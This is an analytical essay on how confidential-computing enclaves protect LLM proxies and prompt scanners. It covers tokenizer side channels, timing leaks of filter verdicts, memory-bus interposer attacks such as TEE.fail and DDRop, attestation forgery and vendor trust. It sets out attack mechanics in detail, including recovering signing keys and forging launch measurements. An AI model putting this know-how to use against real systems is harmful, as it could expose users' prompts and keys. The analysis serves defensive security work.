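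The test conditions favoured the attacker. The guest had a single virtual processor and ran a program made for the test, and the researchers assumed the attacker had already located the vocabulary correctly. A busy proxy handling several prompts at once would produce a trace that is harder to interpret. But a proxy's operator can easily send the preparatory prompts, because it issues the gateway credentials. Restarting the program every hour would stop the attack as tested, but Hornetz and colleagues describe a faster search that needs about 120 prompts instead of 4,000.

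Replies can leak in a similar way when the program converts the model's numbers back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expected this but didn't test it. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) has since reconstructed the output of locally run models from cache traces, and lists llama.cpp and Hugging Face's tokenizer library as vulnerable. *I Know What You Said* (2025) exploits the step after tokenizing, in which the model fetches a stored list of numbers for each token.

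Intel and AMD both leave the problem to software developers. Intel's security announcement *TDXRay* (2026) recommends following Intel's guidelines for writing software that resists side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) describes the techniques as already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Unlike with CacheWarp or Fabricked, then, a client can't protect itself by requiring newer firmware.

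### What a scanner gives away

AEGIS's relay mostly copies bytes from one connection to another, so the memory addresses it accesses depend mainly on the length of the text. It takes token counts from the provider's reply, so it doesn't need a tokenizer. Running one would expose its prompts to an attack like TDXRay's.

Most ways of inspecting text leave traces the host can observe. A pattern matcher looking for API keys might skip quickly through ordinary text and run a slower check whenever it finds "sk-", which begins many keys. If the code for the slower check is on its own page, the hypervisor can use page faults to count the possible keys in the prompt and tell roughly where they are. An attacker could use this to decide which developer's machine to break into.

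Classifiers based on language models usually start with a tokenizer. Portcullis, which masks personal data in an Intel TDX virtual machine, uses such a classifier to find names. The recovery rates for llama.cpp may not apply to Portcullis's tokenizer, but the same kind of leak is likely.

Portcullis's Bloom filter, which checks whether a name has appeared before, could also leak names. To look up a name, the program hashes it and reads the positions that the hash gives. A host that knows the hash function and has a staff list could work out every employee's positions in advance, then watch for them. Adding a secret random value to the hash would make this harder. Hornetz and colleagues consider the same idea for tokenizers and conclude that it isn't a complete solution, because other attacks may not need to know the positions in advance.

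Timing can reveal the verdict to the host even if the scan leaks nothing. Suppose a proxy's pattern checks take 2 ms, and a classifier that runs only after a match takes another 40 ms. A request that leaves the enclave after 42 ms must have matched a pattern. The proxy can avoid this by running both checks on every request and holding each request for the same total time before forwarding it.

A blocked request is harder to disguise, because no call to the provider follows. The enclave could send a harmless request of the same length instead and discard the answer, but the company would pay for the tokens. It may be more sensible to let the host learn which requests the proxy blocked but hide the reason. Every refusal should then have the same length and take the same time, whichever rule caused it.

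On SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor can also learn the verdict from encrypted memory. If the proxy stores "allow" or "refuse" at a fixed address and nothing else in that 16-byte block changes, each verdict always produces the same ciphertext. The hypervisor can learn which ciphertext is which by sending one harmless prompt and one that the filter is sure to block. Storing fresh random bytes in the same block each time prevents this.

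### Comparing the defences

The topic scores below are from McDonald and Bar Or's tests on GPT-4o mini, where these defences were unusually ineffective. Batching worked much better for most of the other models they tested.

| Defence | What it hides | What remains visible | Cost or measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to fixed blocks | Token lengths | Number and timing of records | 19% more data in the example above |
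| Random padding | Exact token lengths | Timing and average lengths | Topic score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Batching five tokens | Length and timing of single tokens | Length and timing of each batch | Topic score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% |
| Adding dummy records | Which records are real | Overall duration | Topic score falls from 98.1% to 93.3%, with 2–3 times the traffic |
| Turning streaming off | The rhythm of the reply | Total length and time | The agent waits for the whole reply |
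| Oblivious vocabulary lookup | Which entries the tokenizer reads | Number of lookups | 53–369 times slower per token |
| Constant-time scanning | Which patterns matched, and where | Length of the text | Every check runs in full on every request |
| Dedicated processor cores | Signals that other customers can measure only on the same core | Page faults, and cache signals that work across cores | The core can't do other work |

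An oblivious lookup arranges its memory accesses so that every word's lookup looks the same. Hornetz and colleagues built one for Llama 3.2's vocabulary. It took only microseconds per token, so they consider the slowdown acceptable for short prompts. Coding agents send much longer prompts. At 5 µs per token, a 100,000-token request would take an extra half second, and the agent would incur this delay at every step.

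AMD recommends constant-time code, which goes further because neither the instructions it runs nor the addresses it reads depend on the secret. Cryptographic libraries already work this way. A scanner could do the same for simple patterns by comparing every pattern with every position in the text and never stopping early. For 100 patterns of 20 characters and a 1 MB request, this requires 2 billion character comparisons. A modern processor can do 32 or more at once, so the scan might take around 60 ms.

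Classifiers are harder. One option is a model that reads single bytes instead of tokens. Its table would need only 256 entries, so the program could read the whole table each time and keep only the entry it needs. This model might be less accurate than a token-based one, so the builder would have to test how many more secrets it missed.

Dedicated cores help against other customers on the same machine but do little against the hypervisor. Whenever the guest stops, the hypervisor can run on the guest's core and inspect that core's cache, which is how TDXRay works. Nitro Enclaves are better protected against an attacker with root on the parent server, because that attacker controls neither the hypervisor nor the enclave's cores. In the AEGIS speed tests, the enclave had a physical core to itself. The parent server may still share the processor's outermost cache with the enclave.

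## Attacks by someone with physical access to the server

An attacker who can open the server can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and one of its memory modules. All data moving between the processor and that module then passes through the interposer, protected only by encryption. Since 2025, researchers have published four such attacks, each of which gets past the memory encryption in Intel's or AMD's server processors with equipment a hobbyist could afford.

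### What server memory encryption leaves out

The server versions of SGX and TDX share the weakness that Heracles exploited on SEV-SNP. Their memory encryption is deterministic, so the same plaintext at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel stops the host's software from reading this ciphertext, but an interposer can read it from the memory bus.

The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can't detect when it reads an outdated value. If an interposer stops a write from reaching memory, the old ciphertext stays there and still decrypts correctly. CacheWarp has the same effect, but the microcode update that fixed it doesn't prevent this attack, because the write is lost after it leaves the processor.

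The original SGX, on desktop processors, had neither weakness. It kept a counter for each block of memory, increased it at every write and used it in the encryption, so the same value produced a different ciphertext each time it was written, and an old ciphertext no longer matched the current counter. The chip couldn't hold all the counters, so the processor stored them in main memory. A second layer of counters protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a few counters on the chip.

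Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain why Intel gave this up for servers in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published on Intel's website in 2021). Developers had started to run whole applications in enclaves, which takes far more protected memory than storing a few secrets. Each extra layer of counters lets the design cover eight times as much memory, but it also takes up space, and fetching its counters slows the program down. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, the change raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048. The old design would have needed four more layers to reach 1 TB, since $8^3 = 512$ and $8^4 = 4{,}096$.

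Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the server version lost some protection against hardware attacks. It still keeps data confidential and detects changes and replays when the attack comes from software. If the attack is on the hardware, it offers no protection from changes or replays, and it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext just once. That protects the data from a thief who removes a memory module and reads it later, but not from an interposer that monitors a running machine.

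### WireTap and Battering RAM

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped server memory and recorded the addresses a processor requested, which it sends unencrypted. These revealed detailed patterns of an enclave's memory use (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). A physical attacker can therefore get some of what TDXRay gives a hypervisor, however well the data is encrypted. But the threat was easy to dismiss because, as Chuang and colleagues point out, earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

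WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, brought the cost below $1,000 in 2025. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer can be made from readily available second-hand electronics, and that the researchers used it to extract a machine's SGX attestation key. The interposer is passive, and Intel (2025) says the researchers built a dictionary that links ciphertexts to plaintexts. This works for data with few possible values, which programs often use when calculating with a key.

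Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead of passively observing it. Its interposer, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros, creates an alias, meaning that two addresses lead to the same physical location. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a malicious enclave could use an alias to bypass the ownership checks on another enclave's memory. Encryption wouldn't reliably stop this, because all SGX enclaves on a machine share one key.

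Intel's firmware therefore checks for aliases when the machine starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on AMD's attestation keys, notes that Battering RAM evades such checks. The interposer can behave normally during start-up and create the alias afterwards. Intel confirms that the researchers could then read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

Both attacks used servers with DDR4 memory and Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and has a different command format that makes Battering RAM's aliases impractical.

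### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues extended the WireTap method to DDR5, still for less than $1,000. They tested it on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

The attacker needs control of the host's software as well as access to its hardware. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before a server can use SGX or TDX, but the researchers' equipment could monitor only one memory channel. The researchers therefore changed the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel.

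The main target was the provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the machine's attestation keys. An SGX enclave holds the PCK, even on a server that uses TDX, so the key is in ordinary memory while the enclave uses it.

A signature of this type is made with a random number $k$. The enclave multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by $k$, derives a number $r$ from the result, and calculates

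$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

where $h$ is the hash of the message, $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. Anyone who also learns $k$ can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$$

To save time, the program processes $k$ a few bits at a time and looks up each piece in a table of precalculated points. With 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit $k$ takes 64 lookups. The interposer can't decrypt the entries, but because the encryption is deterministic, the attacker can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts, see which one appears at each lookup, and piece together $k$. Observing a single signature was enough to extract the key.

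The machine was fully patched, and Intel's verification data listed its status as "UpToDate". With the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX attestation. They tested this on several applications built with dstack, Phala's enclave toolkit. One was a front end for a language model, which passed attestation while running outside any enclave. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as if it came from their own machine. A proxy that runs its scanner on a protected graphics processor is therefore vulnerable too.

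On AMD's Zen 5, researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding didn't stop them because it protects only against the hypervisor. OpenSSL's constant-time signing code didn't help either, because equal values still have equal ciphertexts. TLS servers commonly use the same type of signature in their handshakes, so an attacker could take a proxy's TLS signing key and use it in a relay attack.

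### DDRop

The TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. DDRop, published in September 2026, runs at full speed and can change what the processor reads. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159 per system when ten are built. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the device is the first interposer to interfere actively with DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

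The interposer makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and hides the error report from the processor. Installing it takes only a few minutes at the server, and the attacker can do everything else from software, so the technician who installs it and the intruder who uses it can be different people.

DDRop also works on SGX and SEV-SNP, but its most serious results are on TDX. There, a small Intel software module manages the page tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Before using a new page table, the module fills it with empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, the page keeps the contents the attacker arranged beforehand, and the processor treats them as a valid table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address.

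TDX's integrity mode determines what the attacker can do next. The default mode, logical integrity, marks which memory belongs to protected virtual machines. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, also uses the virtual machine's key to calculate a short code that is stored with each block of memory, so changes made under a different key fail the check. Neither mode provides freshness, which means neither can detect an attacker replacing a block and its stored metadata with an older valid copy.

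| What the attacker does | Default mode (logical integrity) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or corrupts another virtual machine's memory | Works | Blocked |
| Turns on debugging in another virtual machine | Works | Blocked |
| Rewrites the launch measurement of their own virtual machine | Works | Works |

The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so anything they write to the victim's control data decrypts to random bits. Each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of setting the flag that turns on debugging. Once the flag is set, the hypervisor can copy the victim's memory in plaintext and then restore the original control data. A client that rejects debug mode wouldn't notice, because the victim's attestation status is unchanged.

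An attacker can rewrite the launch measurement without relying on chance. They start a malicious virtual machine and replace its measurement with the one published for a trusted proxy. The machine's control data uses the attacker's own key, so they can write exactly what they want. When the machine requests an attestation, Intel's software signs the false measurement as genuine. The nonce and certificate hash are also correct because the malicious program supplies them. A client cannot tell from the attestation that anything is wrong.

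### Why guarding the proxy's server isn't enough

An attacker who puts an interposer on the proxy's own server may be able to read its prompts, provider keys and TLS keys. Locks, guards and cameras help prevent this because the attacker has to reach that particular server, but they don't stop someone from extracting an attestation key from a machine somewhere else.

Suppose a company runs its proxy on TDX in a well-guarded data centre. An attacker who buys a TDX server and extracts its PCK can mount a diversion attack on the proxy's clients without going near the data centre. A client that accepts any genuine TDX machine therefore depends on the physical security of all of them, including those that attackers own. Requiring proof of who owns the machine would remove this dependence.

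DDRop's forged measurement has much the same effect, but the attacker has to keep using the machine with the interposer. An attacker with a stolen key can copy it, sell it or use it on a computer with no enclave support. Either kind of forgery also works against a key service that releases the provider key to any TDX machine with the right measurement.

Firmware updates don't stop an attacker who still has the machine. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with every security update, so a stolen key eventually looks out of date. But the attacker can install the update and extract the new key. Apart from updates, clients have to wait for Intel to learn of the theft and revoke the key.

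AMD's attestation key is harder to get with an interposer, because the security processor does the signing. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a way to extract the key's root seed from EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors using software alone. The attack first runs unauthorised code on the security processor, then exploits weak access controls on the chip's built-in secrets. AMD derives the attestation keys for each firmware version from this seed, so somebody who has it should be able to sign as a fully updated machine, and AMD's published minimum versions would not exclude them. A cautious client could refuse all 7003 processors.

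Preventing server impersonation does not necessarily protect the server's memory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Meta responded to TEE.fail by saying WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop attackers from impersonating its servers. Meta did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD enclaves.

The damage from one exposed server also depends on which secrets it shares with others. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from the enclave on a single machine, which gave them access to the master key and, through it, the whole network's data. A company with twenty proxy servers would be just as exposed if they all shared one TLS signing key, so each server should have its own.

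### Whether physical attacks can be out of scope

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing the 2021 version of the paper by Johnson and colleagues. Intel considers these attacks outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and did not plan to issue a CVE, the usual public record of a security flaw. It said TEE.fail did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no plans for a fix, because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

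Existing processors may not be fixable. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption. Intel recommends cryptographic integrity on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors to protect against aliases like those used in Battering RAM. This is worth turning on because it also stops DDRop from reading other virtual machines, but forged measurements would still work.

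The vendors did document these limits in advance, but they and their customers have also promised more. Johnson and colleagues, in the same paper that lists what the encryption can't do, explain that most cloud companies would like to offer hosting in which customers need not trust them to keep data secret. But a cloud company owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees that the attacks need physical access, but objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly that.

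Schneier's point about the promise and the vendors' point about their specifications are both correct. TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to protect a customer from a cloud company's software and its remote administrators. They do not protect the customer from the company as a whole, because the customer still has to trust it not to tamper with the memory.

The risk of a physical attack may be acceptable for a proxy in a large cloud. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the host's software and access to its hardware, and a technician or remote intruder may have only one of these. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest staff, tampering during delivery and legal orders as possible routes to the hardware. A legal order seems the hardest to guard against, since it could require a cloud company to provide both hardware access and software control.

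Physical attacks are a much greater risk when the proxy's operator owns the server, because the operator then has everything the attack needs. The proxy sellers that Liu and colleagues caught injecting code could buy a TDX server and an interposer, publish clean source code, and pass every attestation check while reading the traffic. Chuang and colleagues describe the same problem in blockchain systems, where people use enclaves to avoid trusting the operators but still depend on them to keep the hardware physically secure.

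One target was BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions on TDX machines. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of users. Flashbots, a company behind BuilderNet, replied that the test used a lab instance with a different security model from the production system, and that BuilderNet did not need to change in response to the attacks. This reply is adequate only if BuilderNet's users can trust everyone who has physical access to its servers.

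### What carries over to Nitro Enclaves

None of the four attacks targeted AWS Nitro Enclaves, which AEGIS runs on, but some of the weaknesses they exploited probably apply there too. Amazon's hypervisor can stop other software from reading an enclave's memory, but not an interposer attached to the memory bus.

AWS encrypts the memory of all servers that use its Graviton2, AMD's Milan, Intel's Ice Lake or newer processors. It uses the chip makers' general memory encryption and describes this as an additional defence against physical attacks. AMD's version, SME, is deterministic, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, though the TEE.fail researchers did not test it. Intel says its memory encryption does not protect against replays by a physical attacker. Someone with an interposer in an Amazon data centre could therefore probably recognise repeated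 values and drop writes.

Dropped writes could be a particular problem when an enclave shuts down. According to Trail of Bits, the hypervisor is responsible for clearing the enclave's memory after returning it to the parent server. If an interposer dropped the writes that clear it, the enclave's old data would remain. AWS mentions separate encryption keys only for servers with SEV-SNP turned on, so the parent and the enclave may well share a key. If they do, the parent might be able to read the old data in plaintext. Nobody has published a test of this.

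An Intel attestation key (PCK) stolen from a TDX server can't be used to forge Nitro attestations, because clients check those against Amazon's root certificate. DDRop's forged measurement doesn't carry over to Nitro either, because it depends on TDX's page tables and control data.

An attack could still take place inside Amazon's own buildings. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, cameras, intrusion detection and at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before staff can reach a data centre floor. AWS also promises that no employee has any way to access a customer's memory, but this promise depends on the design of the Nitro software and its administrative interfaces, which an interposer would bypass. AWS (2026) says its Nitro Security Chip also protects against physical attacks, but according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*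 (2025), it is unclear what part the dedicated hardware plays in protecting enclaves.

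## How much trust the chip maker and the cloud company still hold

Clients can read a proxy's source code and check its measurement, but they have to trust the vendor that the hardware behind the attestation is genuine and works as documented. A dishonest vendor could sign a false attestation, ship altered firmware or hold back a revocation, and a government could order an honest vendor to do the same.

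### What a vendor could do alone

*SoK* (2025), a survey of the parties that users of confidential virtual machines must trust, traces an Intel TDX attestation back to Intel's certificate authority. That authority certifies each processor's PCK, the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. Intel also signs the code of the enclaves that hold these keys. Intel could forge an attestation by creating a key pair on an ordinary computer, certifying it as a processor's PCK, and signing any measurement it chose. The TEE.fail researchers gained the same ability by stealing a PCK. AMD and Amazon could also forge attestations with their own root keys. The vendor would still have to divert the client's connection to its own computer, because a forged attestation doesn't give it access to the real enclave.

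Altered firmware could expose the contents of a genuine enclave. A processor accepts updates signed by its vendor, and the server's owner can't inspect Intel's microcode because Intel encrypts it. Attestations identify most of this code by a vendor-assigned version number, so a special build could report the same number as the public one. Ordinary security software might not detect it either. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security firm Eclypsium of how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model without traditional security tools detecting it.

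| What the vendor could do | What else it would need | What is on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a false attestation | A way to divert the client's connection | Researchers have forged attestations; no known case of a vendor doing so |
| Ship altered firmware or microcode | Somebody to install it on the right server | Serious flaws in genuine firmware; no known deliberate backdoor in these products |
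| Withhold a revocation | Somebody who is using the stolen key or the flaw | Months between a report and its publication; no known case of bad faith |
| Obey a secret government order | Any of the above | No known order aimed at a server enclave |

The lack of known forgeries is only weak evidence that vendors behave well, because a vendor could send a false attestation to a single client, and most clients discard attestations after checking them. Clients could keep the certificates they receive and compare them, which would make a forged one riskier to use.

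### Two companies or one

With TDX and SEV-SNP, one company runs the chip and another secures it, and Schneier describes this separation as what enclaves provide. *Debunking TEE FUD*, a defence of enclaves on Flashbots' forum, concludes that Intel would need the cloud provider to collude in order to attack an enclave in the cloud.

Some attacks don't require the chip maker and the cloud company to work together. Intel can forge an attestation without the cloud company's help, and anyone on the network path can divert the connection. The cloud company can attack the memory with an interposer without involving Intel. Altered firmware needs both companies, but the cloud company might install it unknowingly as a routine update. Separating the two companies still prevents the simplest attack, in which the cloud company logs in to its hypervisor and reads the prompt.

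The separation can also be incomplete, because some clouds run a layer of their own software, called a paravisor, inside the confidential virtual machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the paper behind Data Center Execution Assurance, treats parts of the paravisor as untrusted because they may not be open source. A client who wants protection from the cloud company should therefore check whether the company's software runs inside the virtual machine.

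With Nitro Enclaves, AWS holds the roles of both chip maker and cloud company. It designs the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor, runs the servers and signs the attestations. An enclave protects against an attacker on the parent server or a dishonest proxy operator, but not against AWS, which could change the hypervisor to read the enclave's memory and keep signing the same attestations.

Landau writes in *Web-based cryptography is always snake oil* that a cryptosystem is incoherent if the party it is meant to protect against distributes it. Landau was writing about encryption in web pages, but the principle applies exactly to Nitro as a defence against Amazon, and it also applies to a proxy's client software. If the operator of an AEGIS proxy supplies the sidecar as a prebuilt program that updates itself, the operator can send one client a version that skips the checks. The client should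 build the sidecar from reviewed source or get it from someone other than the operator.

How much this remaining trust matters depends on whom the client trusted before. A company that already keeps its databases and backups with Amazon adds little risk by trusting Amazon with a proxy too. A developer who buys access from an unknown reseller gains a lot, because the enclave replaces trust in the reseller with trust in Amazon.

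### Reviews of Nitro

AWS supports its promises with an outside review, a contract and formal verification. It says even its most privileged staff can reach a Nitro server only through authenticated and logged administrative interfaces, none of which gives access to customers' workloads. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) explains that AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the system's architecture, focusing on specific claims about those interfaces. AWS says it commissioned the review after promising customers more transparency in its Digital Sovereignty Pledge, and that NCC affirmed all of its security claims.

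NCC Group's architecture review is useful evidence that AWS had not built in a way for its staff to gain access. It is weaker evidence about the servers running today, because it examined the design at one point in time. The Spanish edition of the report, *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (2023), includes the usual warning that NCC's services do not guarantee a system's security.

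AWS has since worked on formally verifying the hypervisor, and in 2026 it published a white paper on the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the hypervisor that enforces isolation. A formal proof can cover every possible input, which a review can't. But a Nitro attestation measures the enclave's image, not the hypervisor, so a client can't confirm that the server is running the verified code.

AWS's service terms also include the limits on staff access. Customers have a legal claim if Amazon violates those terms, but they can pursue it only if they learn of the violation.

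### A gap in Intel's list of trusted parts

Intel's 2021 white paper on TDX listed what a user had to trust. Sardar (2024), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, used ProVerif to test whether attestation is secure if everything on the list is honest and an attacker may control the rest. The test covered four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Intel's list | Corrected list |
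|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody can alter the evidence | Fails | Holds |
| Freshness | Nobody can replay old evidence | Fails | Holds |
| Confidentiality | The attestation keys stay secret | Fails | Holds |
| Authentication | The client knows which machine produced the evidence | Fails | Fails |

Earlier formal work missed the problem because it modelled only the attestation protocol. Sardar and colleagues also modelled the initialisation phase, in which the machine creates and certifies its attestation key. An attacker who can interfere at that stage may get their own key certified, and every later signature made with it will look genuine.

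This showed that Intel's list was too short, though it did not involve breaking any chip. A client who followed the list would have underestimated what could go wrong. Intel corrected the list after Sardar reported the problem, but it put the new white paper at the old one's web address, so a company that had based its risk assessment on the 2021 version would have had no obvious sign of the change.

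Authentication fails even with the corrected list, which is the gap that diversion attacks exploit.

### Revocation and recovery

When researchers find a flaw, the vendor decides how serious it is, when to announce it and which versions count as fixed. Canvas' *TEE Foundations* notes that vendors may keep flaws under embargo and then give operators little time to upgrade. AMD, for example, published its advisory on Staleus about nine months after the flaw was reported.

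The next steps differ by product:

- Intel publishes signed data that gives each patch level a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". It offers an early edition around the time a flaw becomes public and a standard edition later, which gives operators time to patch. A client that uses the standard edition keeps accepting unpatched machines in the meantime.
- AMD lists minimum firmware versions in its advisories, and the client has to enforce them.
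- Amazon updates the Nitro hypervisor itself. This can be quick, since no other company has to act, but a Nitro attestation doesn't state the hypervisor's version. The client can't refuse an unpatched server or tell when Amazon has fixed it.

If Intel learns that someone has stolen a machine's attestation key, it can add that processor's certificate to a revocation list, but this protects only clients that have a current copy. The host often supplies the list along with the attestation, and each list is valid for about a month, so a hostile host can keep sending an old one until it expires. A client can avoid this by fetching the list directly from Intel.

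In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key protects secrets that are fixed in the chip's hardware, so no update can change them. Nobody had shown the same attack on Intel's server processors at the time, but if someone extracted such a key from a server processor, clients would have to reject every processor of that generation.

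A client therefore needs its own rule for an "OutOfDate" machine. For ordinary prompts, a fixed grace period of a few days is a reasonable compromise between security and access to the proxy. Rejecting the machine immediately is safer when releasing provider keys, because a stolen key remains useful after the machine is patched.

### Government orders

An order to hand over data differs from an order to change a product. *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) discusses the first kind in connection with Amazon's Ring cameras, where police can potentially obtain any video the company can access. An enclave helps with this kind of order because a proxy operator that can't read the prompts and keeps no copies has little to hand over.

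An enclave helps much less against an order to sign something. In the best-known attempt, in 2016, the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign weakened software for one iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped it after getting into the phone another way. A similar order could require Intel, AMD or Amazon to sign a false attestation or an altered update, and the company might not be allowed to disclose it.

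Using two companies adds little protection if one government has power over both. Intel, AMD and Amazon are all American, so choosing Intel's TDX over Amazon's Nitro does little to protect a European company from a US government order. SC Media notes that confidential computing is supposed to support Europe's plans for a sovereign cloud, but that better protocols still leave users dependent on the hardware maker.

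*Debunking TEE FUD* replies that a government would probably save such a backdoor for matters of national security, and that the risk of Intel turning dishonest is negligible compared with the risk from operators. This is persuasive for most companies. The documented thefts of prompts and keys involve dishonest resellers and intruders, and a government that wants one company's prompts can more easily go to the model provider, which receives them in plaintext. The argument doesn't apply to a foreign ministry or an arms manufacturer, whose traffic is a matter of national security. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers a harder case, in which rival states would use enclaves to monitor compliance with an AI treaty. It finds the reasons for using enclaves compelling but leaves open whether the security assumptions are acceptable.

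### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), published in September 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues against relying on server-side enclaves. It starts from end-to-end encryption, which gives users a mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging service can't read their messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone. When the work is too heavy for a phone, companies move it to their own servers and offer enclaves as the solution. Portnoy and Klosowski dispute that enclaves resolve the conflict between secure messaging and AI.

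*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, takes a similar position on WhatsApp's Private Processing. It calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running any AI on the user's own device. The physical attacks support this position. End-to-end encryption keeps the plaintext off Meta's servers, but an enclave puts it there, and a single hardware flaw may be enough to expose it to Meta, which has physical access to the machines.

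Defenders of enclaves can reply that the heavy computation has to happen somewhere. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) explains that encrypted backups were comparatively simple because no server had to process the data. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but Schneier calls them expensive and esoteric. If the realistic alternative is a server that anybody with root can read, an enclave is a clear improvement. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* adds that attacks on enclaves show there is now a boundary against the server's operator that researchers can test and improve, which an ordinary server lacks. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal and objects to AI companies monitoring their users, also relies on enclaves. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he runs Confer, a chatbot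 whose conversations only the user can read.

Both sides are largely right, because they compare enclaves with different things. A server-side enclave weakens a guarantee that users of private messaging already have, but users of an ordinary LLM proxy have no such guarantee, since the proxy reads everything. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* supports enclaves but concedes the EFF's main point that users cannot fully verify any private AI cloud today, and that enclaves change who must be trusted without removing the need for trust.

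The advice to keep processing local also applies to inspection. A developer's laptop can search a prompt for passwords and API keys before sending it, so no server needs to see them. But the developer, or malware on the laptop, can turn the scanner off. A company could use both a local scanner to catch most secrets and an enclave to make sure nothing skips inspection.

### Open firmware, audits and a second vendor

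Publishing firmware lets outsiders look for flaws. Schlüter and Shinde found Staleus partly by reading AMD's code. To rule out a backdoor, a client also has to know that the published source produced the installed firmware. TDX allows part of this check, because its attestations contain a hash of Intel's TDX module, which a client can compare with the hash of a build from Intel's published source. Nothing similar exists for the microcode or the circuits, and a backdoored processor could report a false hash for the module. *Debunking TEE FUD* suggests that the cryptocurrency industry could eventually make its own enclave chips, but this would replace one trusted manufacturer with another.

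Audits find real faults, as the WhatsApp review showed. They are most convincing when the auditor would suffer from a missed flaw. Sardar cites a 2023 report in *Wired* that Intel let Google Cloud attack TDX before release and that Google found ten bugs. Google had a strong reason to look hard because it planned to rent TDX machines to customers. However, an audit can't show that the vendor won't sign something different later.

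Using two vendors sounds like the strongest remedy, but for a proxy it can make confidentiality worse. Suppose an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave both scan every prompt, and the client proceeds only if both approve it. If an attacker has broken Intel's product with probability $p_1$ and AMD's with probability $p_2$, and the two are independent, then

$$P(\text{false approval}) = p_1 p_2 \qquad P(\text{prompt leaks}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

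If each company's enclave has a 10% chance of being compromised, requiring both to approve lowers the chance of a false approval to 1% but raises the chance of a leak to 19%, because each enclave holds the whole prompt. These figures assume that the two enclaves fail independently, which is doubtful because TEE.fail and DDRop each worked on both companies' processors.

Splitting a secret avoids this problem while the secret is in storage, and *Debunking TEE FUD* proposes splitting one between Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. For a provider key $k$, the operator picks a random string $k_1$ of the same length, calculates $k_2 = k \oplus k_1$, and gives $k_1$ to a key service on SGX and $k_2$ to one on SEV. Neither half alone reveals anything about $k$, so a thief has to break both services.

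However, the proxy has to join the two halves of the key to call the model, because the provider expects the whole key. If the proxy runs on Intel hardware, Intel could forge an attestation with the proxy's measurement and collect both halves. The same limit applies to prompts, because the scanner and the model provider both need the whole prompt.

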